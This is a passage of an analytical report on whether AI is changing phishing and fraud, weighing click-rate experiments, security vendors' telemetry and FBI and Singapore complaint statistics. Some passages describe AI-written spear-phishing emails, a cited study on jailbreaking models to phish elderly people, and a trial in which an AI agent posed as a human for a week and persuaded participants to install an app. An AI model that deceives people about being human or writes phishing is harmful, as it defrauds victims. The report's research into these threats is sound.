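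Recruitment explains much of the difference from the German experiment. The volunteers signed up through university flyers and mailing lists for a $5 gift card or donation. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in which field, so they were expecting something like a message about their own research. The staff in Braunschweig had not volunteered, had already had phishing training, and had just been told to delete anything suspicious.

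Click rates depend heavily on the sample and the email. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), an experiment that predates modern language models, 55% of 1,350 students clicked, and the rates for its three emails ranged from 42% to 78%. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked, or 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study on emails, and the researchers used a set of templates instead of writing to each person individually. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

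The groups in the 54% experiment were also very small. In the control group, 3 of 26 people clicked, compared with 13 of 24 for the experts, 14 of 26 for AI alone and 14 of 25 for AI with human help. The gap between AI and the control group is too large to be due to chance. The tie between AI and the experts is much less conclusive, because with groups this small AI could really have been more than 20 points better or worse.

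The experts also wrote about a research project that would appeal to people in many fields, without researching each recipient. The 34-minute figure comes from a separate exercise, so it's wrong to say that AI matched 34 minutes of expert work. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who got those emails, 72% clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). Thirteen people are too few to conclude much from, but the tie could have looked quite different without the error.

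Heiding and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment to show how fast AI has improved. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30–44% of people clicked on emails by GPT-4, 69–79% on emails that people had written with a method based on the psychology of persuasion, and 19–28% on generic emails. In the later experiment, the click rate was higher for AI emails but lower for both human-written and generic ones. AI therefore narrowed the gap in large part because the human rate fell, which probably reflects different emails and volunteers.

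The researchers' grading of the AI's drafts is better evidence of improvement. In 2023 they judged that three quarters of the drafts needed changes to be credible or relevant. A year later they judged that none needed such changes, and that 71% needed no changes at all. They were grading their own system's emails and knew which year each one came from, but a change this large is hard to attribute to lenient grading.

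### One result quoted as several

The 54% figure is best known from Microsoft. *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), a summary of the company's annual security report, gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails, 4.5 times the 12% for "standard attempts". It cites no study for these rates. According to an endnote, figures without another source come from Microsoft's own incident-response team, so readers would naturally assume the 54% was observed in real attacks.

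Microsoft's data almost certainly comes from Heiding's 101 volunteers. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* covered the same Microsoft report and gave a third figure, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding and colleagues report all three figures, and a separate dataset would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. They first published their click rates in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ten months before Microsoft announced its report in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

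ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that the IT company Kaseya has since used the 54% and 12% figures to explain why attackers had taken up AI. The preprint, the journal article, Microsoft's report and Kaseya's warning all quote the same 14 and 3 clicks, so they are one piece of evidence rather than four. If one more person in the control group had clicked, AI would have looked 3.5 times as effective, and if one fewer had, seven times.

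The control email was not a standard phishing email either. Heiding and colleagues based it on spam from their own inboxes, but email programs kept blocking it, so they toned it down until it got through. The final version mentioned a seminar, which suited the students and academics who received it. Ordinary spam would presumably have got fewer clicks, and in real life most of it would never have reached an inbox.

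Security firms have a commercial interest in high click rates, because they sell email filters and staff training. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but they choose which emails to test and which results to publish, and their customers are not a random sample of employers. Even honest comparisons over time are unreliable. Before Czybik's experiment, the same university ran two training exercises in 2024 with similar password emails. Staff clicked on 5.3% and 7.0% of those emails, compared with 4.1% for the password email in the experiment. A vendor that switched to AI-written emails between two such exercises could easily mistake this variation for an effect of AI. To measure the effect, it would have to send both kinds of email at the same time to randomly chosen people, and publish how many it delivered.

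### Can AI take over the long conversation?

Romance and investment scams can take weeks of friendly messages, so cheaper first emails save the criminals relatively little. In a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners whom they believed to be human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

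The participants also trusted the AI partner more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Some briefly suspected it was a machine, but they accepted its excuses, even after it forgot a participant's name.

The human partners in this trial were university employees with six hours of training, and they may have been much less persuasive than people who do this all day under threat. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps. The researchers told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner, whereas most strangers contacted by a real scammer presumably stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the trial shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect one, and get a favour from almost half of them.

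Criminals have used AI more cautiously than this result might suggest. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, polish wording and draft replies, which a worker then copied into the chat. Fewer than 35% reported experiments such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once, and nobody reported a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage.

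The insiders said the main reason was that forced labour still cost less than access to commercial models. Unpaid workers have to be housed, fed and guarded, but a long conversation uses far more computation than one email. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices and police raids on the compounds to make AI the cheaper option. Until then, AI saves these gangs less money than it would save a lone fraudster, and it probably helps them mainly by letting the same workers reach victims in more languages.

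### From a click to a loss

The success rate s in the loss equation is the click rate multiplied by the share of clicks that lead to a theft, which Heiding and colleagues call q. They found no credible estimate of q in earlier research, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of visits end in a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. There is no particular reason to expect phishing to follow the same rates. At the median, a click rate of 54% gives a success rate of about 1.3%, and the 10.4% from Braunschweig gives about 0.24%.

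The claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on this borrowed number and on an assumed $136 per theft. Heiding and colleagues model a criminal whose time is worth the global average wage. With a 54% click rate, and if 2.35% of clicks pay off, the criminal recovers the cost of building the software after writing to 9,878 people. With the click rate from Braunschweig and the same assumptions otherwise, that number rises to about 66,000. If only 0.6% of clicks paid off, each email would cost slightly more than it earned, and the criminal would never break even.

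Tailoring may also raise or lower q. If an email mentions the recipient's real project, the recipient may still trust the sender when a login page appears. But a tailored email may also attract people who are merely curious, and they may leave as soon as the site asks for a password. In Braunschweig, only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the follow-up survey. Those who had received AI-tailored emails mostly said they clicked out of interest and felt little pressure.

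Some of the most harmful tailored attacks, such as the fake supplier's email to the building firm, don't need the victim to click anything. None of these experiments tested whether AI makes attackers more likely to persuade a clerk to change a supplier's bank details.

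## Are attackers really sending less?

If criminals are replacing mass mail with tailored attacks, security companies should be blocking fewer attacks. The best-known evidence of such a fall comes from Zscaler, which inspects its corporate customers' web traffic. Its count of phishing "hits" rose from 868.5 million in 2021 to more than 2 billion in 2023, then fell by nearly 20% in both 2024 and 2025, to about 1.3 billion. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026) says that stronger defences have disrupted mass mailings and that attackers are using AI to help them move to "fewer, more targeted lures". It concludes that the number of blocked emails is "no longer a reliable proxy for phishing risk".

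That conclusion is probably right, but the data don't show that targeting explains the fall. Other companies' counts were flat or rising, and much of Zscaler's decline comes from one sector whose count had tripled the year before.

### What Zscaler counts

The hits Zscaler counts seem to be web requests, made when somebody on a protected network tries to open a phishing page, although the company describes them as blocked emails. Zscaler lists the websites that sent people to these pages, including Google and Facebook, and 95.2% of the hits came over encrypted web connections. If so, an email whose link nobody opens would produce no hit.

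Better emails get more clicks, so if criminals had successfully traded volume for targeting, visits to fake websites should have fallen by less than emails did, or not at all. In the invented example of the bank, the number of emails fell by 90% but just as many people were fooled, so visits might not have fallen at all.

Zscaler's researchers also write that phishing has become more effective. They base this on a rise in the phishing losses reported to the FBI. Their own hits can't show it, because every hit is an attack that Zscaler stopped.

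The totals depend heavily on large swings in a few sectors. According to Zscaler, hits on education rose by 224% in 2024 and fell by 65.6%, or 187.9 million, in 2025, which implies that they went from about 88 million to 286 million and back to 99 million. Education accounts for more than half of the total fall in 2025, and without it the fall would have been about 10%. Hits on service companies rose by 65.5% to 547.7 million, 42% of the total. Zscaler's researchers present this as a move towards valuable targets, but a rise of 217 million hits on one sector does not suggest that attackers are sending less.

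The series may not measure the same thing every year. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Shift Focus From high-volume Email Blasts To AI-Fueled Attacks*, which covers Zscaler's previous annual report, gives more than 2 billion blocked attempts for 2024, but the newer series implies about 1.6 billion. For 2025, Zscaler's notes on method list both 1,297,255,997 hits and "approximately 2 billion blocked phishing transactions", without explaining the difference.

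Deepen Desai, Zscaler's security chief, used the phrase "quality over quantity" in an interview for McDade (2026), *Phishing Is Down 20%, But Attacks That Get Through Are More Dangerous*. A fall in phishing could be awkward for a company that sells protection against it, but Desai's phrase presents the fall as a reason to buy more. Asked for the single most important defence, he chose splitting up a company's network and planting decoys in it, both of which Zscaler sells. He may well be right, but his company would probably have given similar advice if the count had gone up.

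### Phishing sites and payment fraud

The APWG's headline figure, 853,244 attacks in the last quarter of 2025, is a count of phishing websites. Criminals may advertise one site through thousands of different links, but the APWG counts it once. A gang could therefore send 90% fewer emails without changing the count if it set up as many sites as before.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) counts 3.8 million phishing sites in 2025, slightly more than the 3.76 million of 2024, while Zscaler's hits fell by a fifth. The quarterly count fell 4% in the last quarter of 2025, then rose 13.8% and 10.1% in the first two quarters of 2026. June 2026 had 425,808 sites, the most in any month since April 2023. But the second quarter was still 5% below the same quarter of 2025, so most of the rise was a recovery.

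The APWG's count of email campaigns, which it identifies by subject line, is less useful. The total dropped from 81,710 to 45,355 in the last quarter of 2025. The APWG attributes the drop to mail systems that stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it, so better filters can reduce the count even if criminals send just as many emails. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 35,583 campaigns for the quarter, but the report's monthly figures add up to 50,745.

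Fortra, an APWG member company that sells email security, supplies the figures on business email compromise. Wire-transfer attempts rose 136% in the last quarter of 2025, which looks like strong support for a shift to targeting. The table chains together Fortra's quarterly percentages from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* and later editions.

| Quarter | Phishing sites | Wire-transfer BEC attempts (Q2 2025 = 100) | Average amount requested |
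|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 | 100 | $83,099 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 | 157 | $48,115 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 | 371 | $50,297 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 | 278 | $42,663 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 | 522 | $61,732 |

Over the year, the number of attempts grew fivefold while the average request fell by a quarter, so criminals asked for more money in total. Nobody knows how much of it they got.

Fortra attributes most of the growth to one gang, which it calls Scripted Sparrow. The gang sends accounts departments fake invoices for executive coaching, along with a forged email exchange in which a company executive seems to approve the expense. Fortra calls these emails "highly targeted" and estimates that the gang sends up to six million a month, so it has plainly not given up volume. It resembles the theoretical gang with no limit on its sending, which adds tailored messages without sending fewer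 emails.

Wire transfers made up 17% of the BEC attempts that Fortra saw in both the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Wire-transfer attempts grew by about 40% between those quarters, so the other kinds must have grown about as fast. Most of the others are requests for gift cards, which usually involve much smaller sums.

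### Billions of emails

Microsoft runs one of the largest email services and counts individual emails, so its figures are the closest available to N in the loss equation. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports about 8.3 billion phishing emails detected in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second. The monthly total fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.4 billion in June, another gentle decline, but Microsoft then reported a sharp rise at the end of the third quarter.

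BEC accounted for about 10.7 million emails in the first quarter, or 0.13% of the total. BEC rose to nearly 9 million emails in April alone, which Microsoft attributed to a few large campaigns, and fell back to 3.4 million in May. Changes this size would not be visible in the total for all phishing.

Microsoft's data on fake invoices appear to conflict with Fortra's. Microsoft found that BEC emails asking for payment of an invoice fell by 67% in May and another 77% in June, to less than 0.4% of BEC attacks. In the same quarter, Fortra recorded an 88% rise in wire-transfer BEC, driven by a gang that sends fake invoices. Both could be right, because Microsoft sorts attacks by what the first email asks for, while Fortra sorts them by how the criminals want to be paid. The surge in April may also have pushed up Fortra's total for the quarter.

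### Same fraud, different units

Other security companies reported steep rises in 2026. The antivirus company Kaspersky blocked 19.1 million attempts to open pages posing as shops, banks or payment systems between January and October, 198% more than a year earlier (Williams, 2026, *Phishing attacks on online shoppers nearly tripled in 2026, Kaspersky says*). Kaspersky measures something close to what Zscaler measures, but its count rose while Zscaler's fell. Proofpoint, an email-security company, found that phishing detections grew by a factor of 1.5 worldwide and 4.5 in Europe (Poireault, 2026, *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*). Zscaler's 2025 data had shown hits falling by a third in both Germany and the UK.

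These rises mostly concern 2026, so they don't prove that Zscaler was wrong about 2025. Only the APWG's count of sites covers the same two years as the latest fall Zscaler reported, and that count would change least if criminals sent fewer emails.

Percentages can also differ because the companies count different things. KnowBe4, which sells security training, has reported a 17.1% rise in phishing. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) counts both emails and the campaigns they belong to. In the first quarter of 2026, a group in Vietnam sent 28,491 emails in 461 campaigns, and one in Nigeria sent 29,859 in 78. The two groups look about equally active if we count emails, but the first looks about six times as active if we count campaigns.

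Two measures from the same dataset can move in opposite directions. In Japan, phishing reports to the national anti-phishing council rose by 24.5% in August 2026, while the number of phishing links in them fell by 8%, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026). Criminals were repeatedly reusing the same web hosts.

| Source | What it counts | Whose data | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
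| Zscaler | Blocked requests to open phishing pages | Corporate customers | Down nearly 20% in 2025 |
| APWG | Phishing websites | Reports from members and the public | Up slightly in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Phishing emails | Its email customers | Down 8% in Q2 2026 on the previous quarter |
| Kaspersky, from Williams | Blocked attempts to open fake shop, bank and payment pages | Users of its software | Up 198% in January–October 2026 on a year earlier |
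| Proofpoint, from Poireault | Phishing detections | Its customers | Up by a factor of 1.5 in a year |

### Why Zscaler's count might have fallen

Better mail filters would reduce hits even if criminals sent as many emails as before, because fewer people would see a link to click. Security MEA attributes part of the 2024 fall to stricter standards for checking who sent an email. If filters were responsible, the number of websites criminals set up should have held steady while hits fell, which is what the 2025 data show. But the data would look the same if staff had learned to click less, and Zscaler can't distinguish the two explanations.

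If takedowns were the cause, the fall should be sudden and follow a particular police or company operation. In March 2026 Microsoft and Europol disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing kits to criminals. By June the emails linked to it had fallen 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month to 1.2 million, and no other service had replaced it at that scale. But that drop of about 14 million is only about 3% of the fall in Microsoft's monthly total between January and June. Zscaler's researchers cite Google's action against a phishing network called Lighthouse, but it took place in November 2025, so it can't explain much of that year's decline or any of the previous year's. They also credit takedowns for a fall in hits on pages hosted in Germany, from 227.2 million to 62.4 million. This is about half the size of the total fall, though criminals who lose a German host can often rent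 another elsewhere.

Criminals may also have moved from email to texts, calls and workplace chat. If so, these channels should grow while email shrinks. Crane Authentication, another APWG member, saw text-message fraud grow by 30–40% a quarter in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, text-message fraud grew by 40% and fraudulent calls by 20%. Microsoft recorded nearly ten times as many malicious calls on its Teams chat service at the end of June 2026 as in mid-2025. Its chart shows roughly 10,000 malicious calls a week, while it was detecting more than half a billion phishing emails a week. One call takes far more of a criminal's time than one email, so it is hard to tell whether the shift of effort is substantial or trivial.

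Growth rates for new channels need particular care. ZeroFox, which monitors social media for its customers, reported that threats on Tumblr grew by 200% in the first quarter of 2026. In the same passage, it described Tumblr as having no reported volume in earlier quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Some criminals may have switched from stealing passwords to running scams that ask for money directly. Akamai, which sells web security, found that detections of online scams doubled between July 2025 and June 2026 and overtook phishing (Muncaster, *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, 2026). If criminals have switched, a fall in phishing alone would be weak evidence that fraud as a whole had fallen.

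The fifth possibility is that the traffic Zscaler sees, or the way it classifies pages, changed. The company counts total hits, so its figure also moves when it gains or loses customers or reclassifies pages. This would produce large swings in particular sectors and countries that don't appear in other companies' data. The swing in education fits this pattern, as do a 64% fall in Canada and a 90% fall in phishing pages hosted in Hong Kong. Zscaler's researchers warn that percentages for smaller markets such as Canada can exaggerate real changes, because the company sees less traffic there. They don't give the same warning about sectors.

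### Signs of AI-driven targeting

If AI were causing the fall, campaigns should be getting smaller, first messages should include more details about the recipient, and criminals should be asking for larger sums. But the average request in Fortra's figures fell and only partly recovered.

Some campaigns are still large. Microsoft described one in February 2026 that sent 1.2 million messages to more than 53,000 organisations over three days, and another that sent 1.5 million to more than 179,000 organisations in March. Companies write about their most striking cases, so these don't show how large a typical campaign is. However, Barracuda, an email-security company, found that 90% of high-volume phishing campaigns used rented kits, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally, Warns Barracuda Networks*, so criminals who rent kits have not obviously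 lost interest in volume.

First messages have become less specific, at least in BEC. In the first quarter of 2026, 82–84% of the opening emails that Microsoft saw were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", rising to 87–92% in the second quarter. One campaign on 1 June reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script filled in an executive's name, but the emails went to shared mailboxes such as payroll, not to individuals. Microsoft calls the operation personalised, but its cost was still that of a mass attack, and Microsoft's description mentions ordinary scripting, not AI.

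A generic opening email may lead to a tailored conversation. Schneier and Raghavan argued that AI would help criminals most by answering replies, and a count of opening emails can't show whether that is happening. If tailored emails get past filters more often, they will also be underrepresented in the data people use to look for them. Telemetry can therefore show that mass attacks are continuing, but it can't rule out that tailored attacks are growing too.

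AI may also push some counts up. Zscaler's researchers found 413,524 websites built with AI tools and judged 37,447 of them (9%) malicious. Because AI makes websites cheaper to build, the number of phishing sites should rise even if attackers send fewer emails.

### Do 0.1% of emails cause 66% of breaches?

For its 2023 spear-phishing report, Barracuda examined 50 billion emails in 3.5 million mailboxes and classified nearly 30 million of them, about 0.06%, as spear-phishing. The report's figures are widely misquoted as showing that spear-phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but causes 66% of breaches. If that were true, the total volume of phishing would hardly matter. But the 0.1% is a share of all emails, and because phishing is only a fraction of those, spear-phishing must be a much larger share of phishing. If phishing made up 2% of all email, for example, 0.1% of all email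 would be 5% of phishing.

The 66% can't come from the same emails, because a mail filter records messages, and finding out how breaches begin requires investigating a sample of breaches. Barracuda also used a survey of 1,350 organisations. Half of them had fallen victim to spear-phishing in 2022, but that figure doesn't show what share of breaches spear-phishing caused.

If all breaches began with an email, Barracuda's two percentages would mean that a spear-phishing email is about 1,900 times as likely to cause one as any other email. That ratio means little, because most other emails are harmless newsletters and office messages. If phishing is again taken to be 2% of all email, a spear-phishing email would be about 37 times as likely to cause a breach as another phishing email. By comparison, tailoring raised the click rate only two- to fivefold in the experiments with AI-written emails.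 Some of the difference may arise because targeted attackers choose more valuable victims and try harder after the click, but the two percentages aren't enough to tell how much.

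## Do fraud complaints show fewer but costlier attacks?

The growth in phishing losses that Zscaler's researchers cited is based on complaints to the FBI. The table shows the FBI's figures for phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's name, address or phone number). Figures up to 2023 come from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, and those for 2024 from its *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. The last column is the total loss divided by the number of complaints.

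| Year | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 342,494 | $126.4 million | $369 |
| 2022 | 321,136 | $160.0 million | $498 |
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

From 2023 to 2025, phishing complaints fell by 36% and the loss per complaint grew 18-fold. That looks very much like criminals trading volume for targeting, but the pattern was rare among other frauds. Of the 25 crime types with FBI figures for both years, only phishing and advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay up front for something they never get, had fewer complaints and larger losses in 2025. Seventeen types had more complaints and larger losses.

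Phishing accounted for 19% of all complaints in 2025 but only 1% of the money lost. A few expensive cases or a large batch of complaints from people who lost nothing can therefore greatly change its average loss per complaint, and both seem to have happened.

### Which losses count as phishing

The rise looks so steep partly because reported losses were unusually low in 2023. Reported losses in 2025 were more than 11 times those of 2023 but only 35% above those of 2022.

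The FBI's tables don't explain why phishing and spoofing losses fell by 88% in 2023 while complaints fell by only 7%. A likely reason is a change in how analysts sorted complaints. My Central Oregon's *Americans lost $10.3 billion to internet scams in 2022, the FBI says* (2023) gives the original 2022 figures for phishing alone, which were 300,497 complaints and $52 million. With spoofing included, the totals were 321,136 complaints and $160 million, so spoofing accounted for about 6% of the complaints and two thirds of the losses. If analysts began filing expensive spoofing cases under, say, government impersonation or tech-support fraud, reported phishing and spoofing losses would fall sharply without any change in crime. Losses in both categories did grow in 2023.

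The same could have happened in reverse in 2025, when phishing losses rose by $146 million. About 1,200 BEC cases of average size, less than 5% of the year's BEC complaints, would add up to that amount. Cryptocurrency theft is another possible cause. Only 7,164 of the year's phishing complaints, or 4%, mentioned cryptocurrency, but they accounted for $111 million, more than half of phishing losses. The average loss was about $15,500 in these complaints, compared with about $570 in the rest.

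The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, but its figures for individual crime types add up to about 768,000, so almost a quarter of complaints had no crime type. A page of FBI figures for a single state lists 1,128 complaints under "No Lead Value", with a total loss of zero. Nationally, there were more complaints without a type than phishing complaints, so even a modest change in how many the analysts sort could shift the phishing count by tens of thousands.

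### The missing British complaints

An unusual drop in complaints from the United Kingdom explains the fall in phishing complaints. The FBI received 288,355 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2023, more than half as many as from the United States and over 40 times as many as from Canada. That number fell to 102,692 in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. The FBI does not explain these numbers. Somebody may have been forwarding suspicious emails to the FBI in bulk and then stopped, but that is a guess. It seems unlikely that hundreds of thousands of British victims complained to a foreign police force instead of their own national reporting service.

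The FBI doesn't give the crime types of the British complaints. The table below shows the results if they were all phishing complaints with no losses. The 2023 figure for people over 60 comes from the FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phishing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| All British complaints | 288,355 | 102,692 | 4,106 |
| Phishing complaints left after subtracting the British ones | 10,523 | 90,715 | 187,455 |
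| Phishing complaints from people over 60 | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| People over 60 as a share of the complaints left | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Loss per complaint left | $1,780 | $772 | $1,151 |

On this assumption, phishing complaints grew 18-fold rather than falling by 36%, and the loss per complaint was about a third lower in 2025 than in 2023.

The assumption is crude, but the complaints from people over 60 support it. Their phishing complaints rose 17-fold in two years, which would be odd if phishing complaints as a whole were falling, and went from 1% to 25% of the total. Without the British complaints, that share is almost the same in all three years, which would be an odd coincidence if the British complaints had mostly been about something other than phishing. Bulk reports would probably also lack an age, and the FBI notes that only about half of its 2023 complaints included one.

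The age data also have problems. For 2024 the FBI lists 23,252 phishing complaints from people over 60 but only 2,060 from people in their fifties. For 2025 the numbers were 48,064 and 26,782. Phishing is unlikely to increase as sharply at age 60 as the 2024 figures suggest, so the FBI probably compiled those two figures in different ways.

Complaints from people over 60 provide another check that doesn't depend on the British numbers. Their average loss per phishing complaint was $2,932 in 2021, $4,387 in 2022, $1,175 in 2023, $869 in 2024 and $1,602 in 2025. The average rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025 but remained far below its 2021 and 2022 levels, and the number of complaints went up.

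The British complaints may also distort the FBI's average loss per complaint for all crimes, which rose from about $14,200 in 2023 to $20,699 in 2025. If the British complaints involved no losses, the average without them would have been about $21,100 in 2023 and $20,800 in 2025. In that case, the rise in total losses from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion came entirely from an increase in other complaints.

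### Unpaid tolls

A single wave of mass texts can also greatly inflate the phishing count. In 2024 the FBI received 59,271 complaints about texts demanding payment of supposedly unpaid road tolls. The complainants lost $129,624 in total, an average of $2.19 each, so nearly all of them must have lost nothing.

The FBI doesn't say which crime type it gave the toll complaints. Most couldn't have been classed as government impersonation, which had only 17,367 complaints in total, so phishing is the most likely category. If they were all classed as phishing, the toll and British complaints together made up 84% of phishing complaints in 2024, and the toll complaints accounted for about three quarters of that year's increase in phishing complaints, excluding the British ones.

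Toll texts are a clear example of a mass attack, since the same message suits anyone who drives. The average loss per complaint drops when a wave of them arrives and recovers when the wave ends. An analyst who looked only at the average could mistake the end of a wave for attackers switching to richer victims. The FBI's list of fraud trends for 2025 doesn't include toll texts, so their effect on that year's average is unclear from the figures.

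### Business email compromise before and after ChatGPT

BEC is a better place to look for a change in targeted fraud, because its attacks were targeted long before AI could help. To divert a payment from a building firm to its timber supplier, a fraudster has to know that the two do business and who pays the invoices. The FBI lists several older versions, including hacked supplier accounts, requests for employees' tax forms, and fake instructions to home buyers.

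In 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, business email compromise (BEC) already accounted for 35% of the losses reported to the FBI but only 2.4% of the complaints. The average loss was about $120,000. Rare and very expensive attacks are therefore not in themselves a sign of AI. The table compares BEC with two other costly frauds.

| Year | BEC complaints | Average BEC loss | Investment fraud complaints | Average investment loss | Government impersonation complaints | Average impersonation loss |
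|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,954 | $120,000 | 20,561 | $71,000 | 11,335 | $12,600 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $126,000 | 30,529 | $108,000 | 11,554 | $20,800 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $137,000 | 39,570 | $115,000 | 14,190 | $27,800 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $129,000 | 47,919 | $137,000 | 17,367 | $23,400 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $123,000 | 72,984 | $119,000 | 32,424 | $24,600 |

Between 2023 and 2025, BEC complaints rose by 15% and the average loss fell by 10%. After inflation, the average loss was lower in 2025 than in 2021. More complaints with smaller losses are roughly what the break-even condition predicts if tailoring gets cheaper, because smaller firms then become profitable targets. But the change is small, and a few big cases could account for a good part of it. In March 2023, a construction project in New York lost $50 million to a single BEC fraud, although the FBI had most of the money frozen.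 If the FBI counted the whole amount, that case added about $2,300 to the 2023 average.

Complaints have also grown much more slowly than attempts. Fortra's count of wire-transfer BEC attempts nearly quadrupled between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while BEC complaints rose only 16% from 2024 to 2025. Although some victims won't have complained yet and Fortra's count covers only its own customers, most of the extra attempts probably failed.

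A fraud from the spring of 2025 suggests why good targets may not be enough for a scam to succeed. The FBI describes an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received an email that seemed to come from the company handling the purchase, and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The FBI had already reported that account, so the receiving bank alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the payment. The account's owner was also a victim, tricked by another scam into forwarding $1 million to Hong Kong. The criminals had found two lucrative targets but used the same mule for both, and lost the larger sum.

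The FBI runs a scheme that asks banks to freeze stolen money, mostly in BEC cases until recently. The average sum at stake in each case rose from about $252,000 in 2023 to $298,000 in 2025, but this may reflect which cases the scheme takes rather than costlier attacks. The scheme handles only a few thousand cases a year, and its team took on more international transfers in April 2024 and more tech-support frauds and hijacked bank accounts in 2025.

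### More investment fraud, and a new way to collect money

Investment fraud is now by far the largest category of loss, at $8.6 billion in 2025. Its average loss rose steeply until 2024, but so did the number of complaints. In 2025, complaints jumped by 52% and the average loss fell by 14%.

The FBI runs an operation that warns people who are being defrauded through fake cryptocurrency investments, most of whom don't realise it. This can't explain why the average fell between 2024 and 2025, because the FBI estimates that the operation saved victims more in 2024 (about $286 million) than in 2025 ($226 million).

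Reports of government impersonation almost doubled in 2025 while the average loss rose by only 5%, so the increase in total losses came almost entirely from additional victims.

Tech-support fraud comes closest to the pattern of fewer but costlier attacks. Fraudsters pose as a trusted organization, such as a computer company's helpdesk, and claim that the victim's savings are in danger. In 2024 complaints fell by 4% but losses rose by 58% to $1.5 billion, so the average loss rose from about $24,600 to $40,700. In 2025 the average rose again, to about $44,700, but complaints also rose by a third.

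The way criminals collected the money explains part of this. In 2023 the FBI noticed criminals telling victims to turn their savings into cash or gold and hand it to a courier, and it counted $55 million in such losses between May and December. In 2024 it received 525 such complaints, with losses totaling $219 million, or about $417,000 each. The victims had mostly fallen for tech-support or government impersonation scams, and losses from those two types rose by about $550 million that year. The growth in courier losses would account for roughly 30% of that increase. Using couriers lets criminals avoid the bank transfer limits that would otherwise cap how much they can take from one person, and it doesn't require AI or a better message.

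### Fewer and costlier scams in Singapore

Like the FTC's fraud reports for 2024, other national statistics mostly show more victims rather than costlier attacks. British reports of investment fraud also grew in 2025. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that investment scams also caused the largest losses in the FTC's 2025 data, at $7.9 billion. This is close to the FBI's figure, but the two totals overlap.

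Singapore is the main exception. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* records a 28% fall in scam cases and an 18% fall in losses, so the average loss rose by 13%. The force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports that the median loss also rose, from S$1,389 to S$1,644. A few huge cases can't have caused that rise, because the median is the middle loss when all losses are ranked by size.

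| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam cases | 51,501 | 37,308 | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Total loss | S$1,112 million | S$913 million | S$500 million | S$411 million |
| Average loss | S$21,600 | S$24,500 | S$25,500 | S$24,400 |
| Median loss | S$1,389 | S$1,644 | S$1,682 | S$1,350 |

The mix of scams changed in 2025. The number of e-commerce scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, fell from 11,665 to 6,703. Victims of these scams lose only about S$2,500 each, so having fewer of them raises the average loss across all scams. Meanwhile, cases of criminals impersonating government officials more than doubled, from 1,504 to 3,363, though the average loss per case fell from about S$101,000 to S$72,000. Excluding these two kinds of scam, the average loss fell slightly, from about S$24,600 to S$24,000.

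The police cautiously attribute the improvement to anti-scam measures and public education. Since 2024 Singapore has required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the online marketplace Carousell to take steps against scams, and cases involving these companies fell by 36.5% in 2025. If the measures work best against common scams with small losses, the average loss will rise even if no criminal has become more selective.

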